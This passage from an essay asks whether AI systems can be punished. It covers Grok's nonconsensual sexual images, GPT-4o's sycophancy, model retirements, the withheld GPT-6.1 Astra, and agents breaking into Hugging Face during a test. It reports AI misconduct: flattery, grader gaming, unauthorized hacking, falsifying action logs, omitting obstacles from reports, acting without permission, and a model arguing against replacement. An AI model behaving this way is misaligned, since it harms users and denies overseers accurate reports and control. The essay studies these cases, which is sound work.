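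- **The European Union.** The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. The European Commission's investigation has not yet produced a result.
- **The United States.** Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer protection law, and Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 for each violation. More than a dozen people have also sued over images of themselves.

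British law treats an AI image that a user shares on X like any other post, but Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. A woman whose neighbour makes such an image of her is wronged whichever service he uses. This gap does not depend on whether anyone deserves punishment, so legislators could close it by amending the law.

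The European Union has since banned AI tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their permission. The ban took effect in December 2026, so it can deter companies in the future but cannot be used to punish anyone for what they did in January.

The American cases also show that a court can condemn a company for the wrong thing. Consumer protection law punishes companies for misleading or mistreating their customers. If Virginia wins, the court will have condemned the company largely for telling people that Grok was safe. The women in the images may never have used Grok, and they complain that it humiliated them. On Feinberg's view of punishment, even a very large fine would not express that complaint unless the court also condemned the company for the images.

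Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing the company because Grok users made sexualised images of her. It replies that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy.

### Soldiers who obey and officers who order

The law on superior orders, which deals with soldiers who commit crimes because an officer told them to, suggests that Grok's compliance did not reduce the requesters' responsibility. Sparrow's view that an agent's autonomy limits other people's responsibility could support the opposite conclusion, because Grok could refuse and sometimes did, although it is far less autonomous than the aircraft he discusses.

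In June 1918 a German submarine sank the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship, and then fired on survivors in the lifeboats. The commander, Helmut Patzig, who gave the order, never stood trial because the authorities could not get hold of him, but in 1921 a court in Leipzig convicted two of his officers. It accepted that subordinates may usually trust that their orders are lawful, but not when everyone knows the act is a crime.

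After the Second World War, the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal allowed judges to reduce a defendant's sentence because he had followed orders, but not to acquit him for that reason. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, obedience excuses a subordinate only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The statute also makes anyone who orders, solicits or induces a crime criminally responsible for it.

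When a soldier obeys a criminal order, the law can hold both him and the officer who gave it responsible. The soldier is a full moral agent who could have refused, but his autonomy does not remove the officer's responsibility. A court can give each of them the sentence they deserve, without dividing one sentence between them.

Sparrow could fairly defend his example by answering that his officer ordered a lawful mission and the aircraft chose the massacre, so she is not guilty of anything like Patzig's crime. The law on superior orders refutes the general claim that an agent's autonomy leaves nobody else responsible, but only where someone wanted the crime. Compliance with a harmful request is such a case, because a man who asks for a sexualised picture of a child has solicited it, whether or not Grok was free to refuse.

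The comparison also weakens the company's defence that its users asked for the images. A soldier who disobeys an order may go to prison, but a company that turns down a customer loses a sale. If the soldier's excuse fails when the order is plainly criminal, the company's should fail at least as easily, and a request for a sexual image of a child is plainly criminal. Requests about adults are less clear, because a photograph does not show whether the person in it has agreed. An instruction to assume good intent makes some sense when a user wants to alter a picture of herself, but not once a user has told Grok that the subject objects.

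### What would be left for Grok

If courts convicted every requester, fined the company the maximum amount, and imprisoned any manager who knowingly let the tool make illegal images, would Grok still deserve punishment?

Punishing one offender does not reduce what another deserves. If two men rob a bank and police catch only one, his ten years in prison do not shorten the sentence the other deserves. Fully punishing everyone else would leave nothing for Grok only if guilt were a fixed total, like the 100% of fault that Nguyen and colleagues' jurors had to divide. Whether Grok deserves any punishment depends on whether it was culpable.

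The best evidence that Grok is culpable is that it refused some requests, which suggests that it could tell right from wrong and complied with others anyway. But the company says that separate classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, check each request before Grok makes an image and check the image afterwards. A refusal may therefore come from a filter and give no evidence about the part that makes the images. When a soldier refuses one order and obeys the next, the same person has considered both. We cannot assume that a single part of Grok considered both the requests it refused and those it fulfilled.

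A victim may still be angriest with Grok, because its account posted the picture. She can reasonably demand that it stop making such images and that X remove the ones Grok has posted. Both steps would help her, and neither depends on Grok being guilty.

### When the gap reopens

The simple answer, that the requester is guilty, depends on there being a requester whom someone can find and fairly blame.

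Sometimes nobody can find the requester. The company's figures amount to roughly one arrest for every 300 reports, although several reports may concern one person and arrests can come months later. The reports also go to an organisation that deals with crimes against children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that children appeared in fewer than 1% of the sexualised images, so reporting does little for the adult women in the rest. An untraceable requester does not create a retribution gap as Danaher defines it, because someone does deserve punishment. But the result is much the same for the victim, who may be as tempted as anyone in a true gap to blame whoever is within reach.

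The requester may also be a child, such as a 12-year-old who asks for a sexualised picture of a classmate. Courts in England can convict children from the age of ten, as they did James Bulger's killers, but few people would think a 12-year-old deserves the same punishment as an adult. Simpson and Müller's point about Joseph Kony applies in a milder form, because adults who put a dangerous tool within a child's reach can be responsible for what the child does with it. Companies can find out whether children are getting past their age checks. During its investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts without proof of age could still see pornography on X. It said this was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it.

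The retribution gap is widest when the requester did not know he was causing harm. He may have believed the photograph showed an invented person, or asked for an innocent change and received something sexual. If his ignorance excuses him, whether anyone deserves punishment depends on the company. If the company tested its safeguards properly and the failure was rare, nobody does, and the victim faces the gap that Danaher described.

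Finally, many people may each do a little harm. If a thousand users each ask for one mildly degrading picture of the same politician, any one picture might be a bad joke, but together they make it miserable for her to appear in public. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. He concluded that each acts wrongly because of what they do together. If he is right, every user deserves some blame, but a thousand small fines would hardly seem an adequate response to what happened to her.

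Each of the thousand users contributed a small part of the harm, but the company took part in every request, and only it could have stopped all of the harm at once. The more people contribute to such a harm, the stronger the reason to look at whoever supplied the tool.

### Whom restriction burdened

Restriction is the main thing that anyone has done to Grok itself, since the company and two governments limited what it could do or who could use it. In each case the burden fell on somebody else:

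| Measure | Who imposed it | Who bore the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Image tools for paying users only | The company | Users who did not pay |
| Blocks on revealing images "where it's illegal" | The company | Users in those places, whatever they wanted the tool for |
| Suspended accounts | The company | The suspected users |
| Temporary national bans | Malaysia and Indonesia | The company and everyone there who used Grok |

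As far as anyone knows, these measures were not bad for Grok. It has no known wish to make images that a filter could frustrate, so the hard treatment condition fails. The subscription rule may not have burdened the company either. Virginia says that the rule did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". If so, it increased the income of a possible culprit, which a penalty would not normally do.

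The measures also fail other conditions for punishment. The company restricted its own product and was not acting for a legal system. If the company is the offender, it imposed the measures on itself, whereas Hart requires people other than the offender to impose a punishment. Nor did anyone condemn Grok by restricting it. Ofcom called X's January measures "a welcome development", which describes a repair better than a punishment.

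The bans in Malaysia and Indonesia come closer to punishment, because states imposed them on a company that they blamed. The US Federal Trade Commission similarly banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. This penalized Rite Aid but did not affect the software. Restricting a tool can therefore be part of a penalty when an authority imposes the restriction on people who wanted to use the tool.

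Restriction makes more sense as incapacitation, although the results have been mixed. The company says it now refuses any request for explicit images of children or real people and keeps adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics. But Reuters' tests in February and the charges in Pennsylvania suggest that the first restrictions were incomplete, and people can look for another tool when Grok refuses. When the European ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps*.

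### Who faces consequences after AI harm

The Grok case has been unusually prominent. To see what normally happens, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, classified the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public database of harms involving AI and similar technology. One incident could have several responses. The most relevant are these:

| Response | Incidents | Who most often took it |
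|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | Regulators and governments (220) |
| Legal action | 176 | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | AI companies (97) |
| Fines, charges, dismissals and similar penalties | 114 | Regulators and governments (101) |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | AI companies (109) |
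| Compensation | 65 | AI companies (53) |
| Withdrawal of a product, feature or dataset | 47 | AI companies (39) |

About one incident in nine led to a penalty, and half led to a public statement. The last column counts who took each action, so it does not show how many penalties fell on companies and how many on individuals. Xiao and colleagues say many formal penalties targeted corporations, and criminal prosecution of individuals was rare. In their example of a prosecution, which resembles the Grok cases, police arrested a Massachusetts man for cyberstalking after he used AI tools to make fake nude images of a victim and to impersonate her through chatbots.

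The counts are approximate because a language model did most of the classification. It agreed with human coders on 87% of actions and 79% of the parties behind them, so the smaller numbers could be quite inaccurate. The database covers incidents up to December 2024 and depends on news reports, so it may miss quiet settlements and internal discipline.

Xiao and colleagues class fines, charges and dismissals as "remedy", which responds to past harm, and redesign and withdrawal as "reform", which aims to prevent future harm. Microsoft's permanent shutdown of its chatbot Tay, which had repeatedly posted offensive messages, counts as reform. The researchers did not sort responses by theory of justice, so this does not prove that nobody meant to punish Tay. But they treat what companies did to AI systems as prevention, while the penalties fell on people and organisations.

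### Grok's apology

Public statements are also the easiest response. In early January some news reports attributed one to Grok itself, saying it had apologised for an image of two minors. Critics objected that a program cannot apologise and that such reports obscured the company behind it.

The critics have a good case. Chatbots write apologies on request, and will often write a defiant refusal to apologise if the next user asks for one, so neither text is evidence of regret. Only the company, not Grok, could take the steps that make an apology worth having, such as changing Grok's safeguards or compensating the people in the pictures. Pulso, by contrast, attributes the admission of 2 January to X, so its readers can see who was able to repair the fault.

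Reports that a chatbot has apologised can produce moral scapegoating without anyone intending it. They give angry people a culprit that seems to accept the blame, although it probably does not deserve any. It is not known whether these reports made anyone less angry with the company, but they did not protect it from the authorities. Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain itself and opened an investigation on 12 January, and Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, not Grok.

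The company's own explanation, which blamed the users, may have diverted blame more effectively. Many of the users were guilty, and blaming a guilty person is not scapegoating, but it can still help an accomplice if people assume that one culprit is enough. By the summer, Stanciuc reports, the company was asking a court in Texas to hold a user responsible for images that Grok had produced, while a claimant in London was asking the High Court to hold the developer responsible for what users do with Grok.

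## GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3: are retraining and retirement punishments?

xAI mostly limited what people could do with Grok. OpenAI has gone further, withdrawing some of its models and retraining others. Withdrawal and retraining act on the system itself, which makes them more plausible as punishments than a filter or a subscription rule.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says more bluntly that it endorsed harmful statements.

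Suppose a woman tells this version that she is going to drive to her former employer's house tonight and confront him. A sensible friend would tell her to wait until morning, but the chatbot complies with her wish for approval and tells her how brave she is. If the visit ends in violence, she is culpable, like the man who tampered with the brakes, but people may also want something done about the chatbot.

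### What OpenAI reversed and what it changed

OpenAI monitored the update over a weekend. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. The edit gave the same model different instructions, and the rollback replaced one set of weights with an older set, so neither step altered any weights.

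Retraining came later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes plans to change training techniques to steer the model away from flattery, and to use feedback in a new way that gives more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also decided to test for sycophancy before each launch.

The fault arose in training. To update a model, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

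For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users liked the new version in small trials, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

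The model therefore did what its training had made likely, and the company accepted responsibility for that. Few people would think it fair to punish a dog for a trick its owner had rewarded.

### Punishment, treatment or repair

Removing a hand can serve different purposes. A court that orders a thief's hand cut off, as some legal systems have done, is punishing an offence. A surgeon who removes a patient's gangrenous hand is acting for the patient's good, and a shopkeeper who removes a mannequin's cracked hand is looking after the shop.

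OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o were repairs in this sense. The company explained them in terms of what users had experienced and what it had overlooked. It neither condemned the model nor claimed to be acting for the model's benefit. Retraining would be treatment only if the model had a good of its own that retraining could serve.

If an AI system were a legal person, retraining it could be either treatment or punishment. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider what American courts should do if such systems ever exist. They suggest that courts could order retraining for a dangerous AI, as they can order psychiatric treatment for people. They also include permanent alteration among the sentences a court might pass after a conviction. The same change to an AI's weights could therefore be a treatment or a sentence, depending on why the court ordered it.

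A court's reasons are not enough to make something a punishment, though. If a judge sentenced a statue to lose its nose, the statue would not be punished in any sense that matters to a retributivist. To judge whether retraining can be the offender's own punishment, it helps to ask whether the system understands why people are changing it, whether it remembers what it did, and whether it is still the same agent afterwards.

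#### Understanding

A user who clicks thumbs-down may think the answer was false, rude or merely unwelcome, but the rating does not record which, and the training process treats all three alike. Later versions produce fewer answers like the ones rated low, but they can do so without representing flattery as wrong.

OpenAI's edit to the system prompt came closer to giving the model a reason, because a system prompt can contain an explanation. But the edit was meant to improve later answers, and it could do this without mentioning earlier ones. This matters a great deal to theorists such as Duff, who think punishment should lead the offender to repent of a particular act, but much less to someone who only wants to prevent the act from happening again.

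#### Memory

A model's weights do not normally record its conversations. ChatGPT can store some information about a user for later conversations, but this does not let the model remember what it did to other people.

People forget their crimes too. A drunk driver who remembers nothing of the crash still goes to prison, and most people think this is fair. He can learn from witnesses what he did and come to regret it. A developer could similarly show a retrained model its old flattering answers, and it would probably describe them as bad. But it would describe flattering answers from a competitor's chatbot the same way, and it could not tell which were its own unless someone told it.

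The driver also has to rely on what other people tell him, and their report matters to him because he was in fact the one driving. So the model's lack of memory matters less than whether the model reading the transcript is the one that wrote it.

#### The same agent

The philosopher John Locke called "person" a forensic term, by which, Alexander and Simon explain, he meant that we can hold someone to account, or to a promise, only if they persist over time. A product name is a poor guide to what persists in a model. By spring 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, all under the same name.

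The rollback replaced the version of GPT-4o that flattered people with an earlier one, rather than reforming it. In much the same way, a firm might dismiss a clerk and rehire his predecessor, who has not learned anything from the clerk's mistakes.

Retraining is harder to judge, because the new weights derive from the old ones and may differ from them only slightly. People also change a good deal without becoming someone else, so we can blame a man of sixty for a murder he committed at twenty. But there is only one of him, whereas a developer can retrain a copy of a model and keep the original. The retrained copy then looks more like a descendant of the offender than the offender itself.

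A retrained model has the same weights whether the developer overwrites the original or keeps a backup, so it would be strange if its guilt depended on the backup. Anyone who wants to punish a model by retraining it has to accept that strange result or explain why guilt passes to a model's descendants.

Alexander and Simon doubt that current language models have the identity that accountability requires. Each short-lived instance of a model can adopt a range of characters. A character may behave consistently from one instance to another, but they do not think this is enough for identity. They can more easily imagine a persistent identity in a robot that stores its memories and does all its thinking on its own hardware, and that nobody can back up.

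The amount of retraining also matters. Slight retraining leaves the offender in existence but hardly burdens it. Retraining that gave a model different values and a different manner might replace the offender, and in that case nothing that remained would have been punished.

### Persuading an offender or altering one

Zając counts reprogramming and retraining as ways of rehabilitating a robot. But rehabilitation can work in very different ways. One burglar might meet an old woman whose house he robbed, learn that she can no longer sleep, and decide to stop. Another might have an operation that makes him feel sick whenever he touches a stranger's door. Neither commits another burglary, but the first responded to a reason that he could have rejected, while the second may still see nothing wrong with burglary.

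The nearest equivalent to persuasion for a language model is text in a conversation. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a short instruction stopped every programming agent from cheating, but it had to be included in each run. Similarly, an argument that changed a model's answers in one conversation would have no effect on the next, whereas the burglar is still persuaded a week later because he remembers the old woman. A developer who wants a lasting change has to put the argument into every conversation or alter the weights.

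The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes imposed retraining as brainwashing, according to Alexander and Simon. They think it may be possible to distinguish brainwashing from education. If so, a court that ordered retraining would have to choose education where feasible, because human rights law requires states to use the least restrictive means of achieving a legitimate aim.

They leave open where the line between education and brainwashing falls. If education must work through the learner's own judgement, reinforcement learning looks like brainwashing. But parents praise and scold small children long before the children can weigh reasons, and this is an ordinary part of bringing them up. Small children have no settled values for their parents to override, and neither does a model when its developer first trains it. Retraining is more troubling if the model has since acquired values that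 it understands and would defend.

GPT-4o's flattery was probably not a value of this kind. OpenAI had produced it by accident in the latest round of training, so removing it was more like correcting a bad lesson than breaking someone's will. But if a model refused on principle to help with crimes and its owner retrained it to obey, that would resemble brainwashing, even if the owner had no wish to punish it.

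### Why negative feedback is not a penalty

Engineers sometimes talk of punishing a model during training. They use the word as psychologists do when studying conditioning, where a punishment is any consequence that makes the behaviour it follows less frequent. A hot stove punishes a child who touches it, although she has broken no rule and the stove has no authority over her. By the same definition, a burglar's prison sentence is not a punishment if he commits just as many burglaries after his release.

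The psychologist's definition therefore depends only on what happens to the behaviour, a factor that Hart and Feinberg's six conditions leave out. A low rating in training meets the psychologist's definition if it makes a kind of answer rarer, whether or not anyone has committed an offence.

Even the comparison with conditioning is loose. A rat that gets a shock when it presses a lever feels the shock and then avoids the lever. A language model writes an answer, and a separate calculation uses a rating of that answer to adjust the model's weights. The model does not normally receive the rating as input, so it may never detect that its answer was rated badly.

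The April update also shows that users can give good conduct low ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. If someone asks whether his business plan is sound, gets an honest no and clicks thumbs-down, training on that click makes honesty slightly less likely. This punishes the model for telling the truth in the psychologist's sense, but not in the ordinary sense, because the model did nothing wrong. The flattery that followed was behaviour users had rewarded.

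### Why the companies retired the two models

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the faulty update. It had also withdrawn the model when it released GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying subscribers said they needed more time and preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) gave two main reasons for the final retirement: newer models had the improvements to personality and creative work that these subscribers had wanted, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

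Some of the remaining users were very attached to GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users revolted, partly because they found the newer model cold. The retirement most clearly harmed these users, who had done nothing wrong.

GPT-4o's retirement does not seem to have been a punishment for being too agreeable, though many people had criticised it for that. OpenAI did not mention any offence, and it retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it also retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March. GPT-5.1 was one of the models whose personality OpenAI had improved in response to complaints from GPT-4o's admirers, so its retirement is hard to explain as a penalty for a bad personality.

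Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 because of the expense of keeping it available. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) explains that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. The company had no complaint about Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* praises the model's honesty and emotional sensitivity, and describes it as Anthropic's most aligned model at its release in March 2024, meaning the one that best matched its makers' intentions and values.

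These retirements do not meet the condition that punishment must be for an offence. In many countries judges must retire at a fixed age, and the authorities can also dismiss a judge for taking bribes. Both remove the judge from the bench, but only dismissal is a response to wrongdoing. Nobody would say that a judge who reached the age limit had been punished, even if she had wanted to stay.

Anthropic's promises of November 2025 make retirement look even less like a penalty. The company promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it, record any preferences the model expressed about future models, and keep the record with the weights, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet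 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its retirement, and asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who would miss a retiring model.

Anthropic had several motives, including the interests of users and researchers and the possibility that models have experiences that matter morally. It also hoped that models would be less likely to misbehave to avoid retirement if they found it less worrying. People who impose hard treatment intend it to be unwelcome, but Anthropic was trying to make retirement more welcome.

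### GPT-6.1 Astra: holding back a model before release

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model because of its conduct. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 September that the company was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor at being honest with users and asking permission. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

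This resembles preventive detention, in which a state confines someone because of what he may do. The public had not yet used GPT-6.1, and OpenAI used its behavior in tests to predict how it would act after release, much as a parole board uses a prisoner's conduct to predict whether he will reoffend.

Alexander and Simon discuss American laws that let states keep confining sex offenders they think are still dangerous. The US Supreme Court upheld one of these laws in 1997, in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, holding that the confinement was not punishment. Critics object that the distinction means little to the person confined. Preventive detention is controversial because of what it does to that person, and there may be nothing comparable in GPT-6.1's case, since it had no public life to lose and nobody has suggested that it minded waiting.

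A car that fails a crash test is in some ways a closer comparison. Jain described a trade-off between making a model stay within its limits and making it persist when a task becomes difficult. Engineers talk about designs this way, but a judge would not excuse a defendant's lies because he worked hard. The comparison with a car seems incomplete only because the tests were partly about honesty, which we usually consider a matter of character.

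OpenAI did not destroy GPT-6.1 Astra. It planned to find out what had caused the problems and to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.2 may still be more candid than GPT-6.1, since OpenAI's comparison was with GPT-6. But holding back GPT-6.1 evidently did not make its successor fully reliable in reporting its own work.

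### Does a model lose anything?

The word "retirement" exaggerates what happened to these models. GPT-4o remained available to developers through OpenAI's API. Paying subscribers can still talk to Claude Opus 3, and others can apply for access. Opus 3 also received more from Anthropic than most prisoners receive from the people who sentence them. In its interview, it expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, where it was to write weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them.

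Opus 3 also described itself in the interview as "at peace with my own retirement." Anthropic warns that interviews are imperfect evidence, because a model's answers can depend on the context and on whether it believes the interview is genuine and trusts the company. Anthropic also trained Opus 3, so we would expect a gracious answer whether or not retirement was bad for the model. If we take the answer at face value, Opus 3 resembles the prisoner who does not mind prison.

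Some models have behaved in tests as if they wanted to avoid being altered or replaced, but this does not show that they suffer. A system with any goal has a reason to avoid changes that would stop it pursuing that goal, just as the trading agent had a reason to avoid fines. In Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence especially when its replacement would not share its values, which fits this explanation. Language models may also be imitating the many characters, including robots, who plead for their lives in the human writing they learn from.

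These explanations do not prove that models feel nothing. Evolution explains why a dog pulls its paw away from a fire, and the dog still feels pain. But a dog has a nervous system like ours and shares ancestors with us, so we have grounds for interpreting its behaviour as we would our own. We lack such grounds for a language model. Anyone who dismisses Opus 3's contentment as a product of its training needs a special reason to treat another model's protests as sincere.

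Alexander and Simon distinguish two ways to shut down a future AI person. An off-switch suspends it while saving its weights and current state, and a kill-switch destroys it. In their view, a suspended system is much like someone in dreamless sleep, except that the sleeper grows older. Suspending a system for ten years would be a much lighter sanction than imprisoning a human for ten years, because the system could resume exactly where it stopped, while the prisoner loses ten years of life.

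Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's promise to keep model weights as evidence that companies can afford this kind of suspension. But the promise does not cover the state of each conversation. If the agent is a particular instance, with whatever it has learned from talking to one person, keeping the weights does not preserve it. Alexander and Simon also point out that a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion. Anthropic has left open the possibility of running its old models again, but has not promised to do so for all of them.

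### Empty sanctions and cruel ones

Retirement may be meaningless as a punishment. Suppose the neighbour who lost his leg demands justice, and the company that made the chatbot announces that it has held the model to account by retiring it. If the company was going to replace the model that month anyway, it loses nothing by retiring it. The announcement may also draw public attention away from managers who had ignored warnings, which would be moral scapegoating. OpenAI did better in 2025, when it explained GPT-4o's flattery as the result of its own decisions.

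The opposite danger is cruelty. If a model were a moral patient, people who retrained or deleted it could seriously harm it, perhaps for behaviour they themselves had caused. Companies update and replace models so often that they might do this many times before anyone noticed. Sparrow's dilemma about machines that can suffer also applies here.

Keeping a retired model's weights is a sensible precaution against cruelty. Many people prefer prison to execution partly because a court can release a prisoner who turns out to be innocent, and a developer who has kept the weights can likewise bring the model back. But this precaution makes the sanction lighter, so it does not address the worry that sanctions on machines are empty. Punishing any culpable people addresses that worry better, because it does not depend on what a model can feel.

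### A hearing before alteration or deletion

In October 2026, Alexander and Simon published a proposal to give some future AI systems a right to due process, meaning fair procedures before the state takes away someone's life, liberty or property. The proposal excludes current language models, which they do not consider persons. To qualify, a system would need capacities such as reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity, the ability to keep promises, and perhaps consciousness.

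The proposal is a response to critics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who worry that if AI systems had rights, nobody could legally switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon argue that the law already lets states quarantine the sick and confine people who are a danger to others, if they follow proper procedures. Suspending an AI person would restrict its liberty without ending its existence.

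Under their scheme, a specialised monitoring system that was not itself a person would immediately suspend any AI person that met published indicators of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Because the suspended system would be inactive, an agent it had chosen in advance would speak for it. The board could extend the suspension but would have to review the case at regular intervals, and the government might have to justify each extension.

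An AI person that had already caused serious harm would face a trial, with a higher burden of proof because the sentence might be permanent alteration or destruction. Alexander and Simon regard deletion as equivalent to the death penalty and would require the same standards for it. They also want courts to examine compulsory retraining with the greatest care, even when it is meant as treatment.

The amount of protection would depend on a test that the US Supreme Court adopted in 1976 in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Courts weigh what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and whether more safeguards would help, and the government's interests. The test suits machines quite well. A mistaken suspension does little damage if someone has saved everything, so a hearing afterwards may be enough. A mistaken deletion is final, and a mistaken retraining may be almost as bad if nobody has kept the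 original.

Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI might need a robust inclination to act morally to count as a person, and they think a system that nobody could align would probably not qualify. By that criterion, a machine that had knowingly helped to kill someone would look like a poor candidate for personhood. If no state had recognised it as a person before the crime, the crime could become a reason to delete it without a trial. Human murderers don't lose their right to a trial by showing that they are wicked, and a machine capable of guilt would need one just as much.

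## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: which of hundreds of agents would be punished?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. A human who did this would end up in court, but so many agents took part that it is hard to say who the defendant would be. Nobody had asked for the break-in, whereas users had asked Grok for the images it made. OpenAI had told the agents to hack a target inside a test, and, as KQED put it, they "were not told to leave the building".

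METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July, running on several models, and meant to keep them apart. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be done as set, so they looked for a way to fool the program that graded them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in gained them nothing.

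### What the agents knew

Early accounts made the agents sound innocent. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its models had no malicious intent, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR found that agents had joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes reasoning that some agents wrote before acting, including one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

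These accounts are compatible. A student who climbs into a school at night to read the exam paper may not want to damage anything, but he knows he is not allowed in. The agents' reasoning is better evidence of knowledge than Grok's refusals, which may have come from a filter. But it does not settle whether the agents were culpable, because a program might write "unauthorized" without understanding why authorisation matters.

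Another agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. A different agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. If the agent that paused were a person, it could not plead superior orders, because the other agent had no authority over it.

Even if the agents that joined were culpable, a court would still have to decide whom or what to charge.

### One agent

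One agent organised much of the effort to fool the grader, from which the attack grew. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. Its role makes it the obvious choice for punishment, but organising the cheating is not the same as breaking into Hugging Face. At one point in the break-in, the agents were waiting for a signal from a different agent.

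The penalty would presumably be to end the agent's run. But many of the runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not discover, and OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July. Even an agent that was still running had only a test to finish, and ending a run that was about to end takes nothing from the instance.

A court could not easily solve this problem by bringing the agent back. Instances of a language model differ mostly in the text they have read and written, so a developer who had saved an agent's text could give it to a new copy, which would carry on from the same point. To punish the agent by ending it, OpenAI would first have to revive it. OpenAI could also revive ten copies, each with an equal claim to be the culprit.

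### Seven hundred agents

Charging every agent that joined avoids having to identify a leader, but it makes the length of the sentence hard to set. Suppose a court thinks the break-in deserves seven years of suspension, the sanction that Alexander and Simon imagine for an AI person. If the 700 agents share the sentence, each is suspended for less than four days. If each serves all seven years, as human robbers would, the total is 4,900 years.

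The larger total is no objection when the robbers are human, because each is a separate person with a life to lose. It is less clear whether 700 copies of a program are 700 offenders or one offender acting in 700 places. The number of agents also depends on how OpenAI divided the work. If the company had launched seven agents and let each work a hundred times as long, they might have done the same damage, but the total sentence would be 49 years.

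The agents also did different things, so they would not all deserve the same sentence. A court would need reliable records to tell which agent did what. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

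They had done extensive research on falsifying these records because they expected the grader to read them and disqualify cheats. This is a real example of a danger in Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal, that a capable agent may respond to a threatened penalty by learning to hide. Threatening each agent separately might not work either. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments because the results would help the others. An agent that will accept a loss for the group has less reason to fear a penalty that falls only on itself.

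### The weights and the model version

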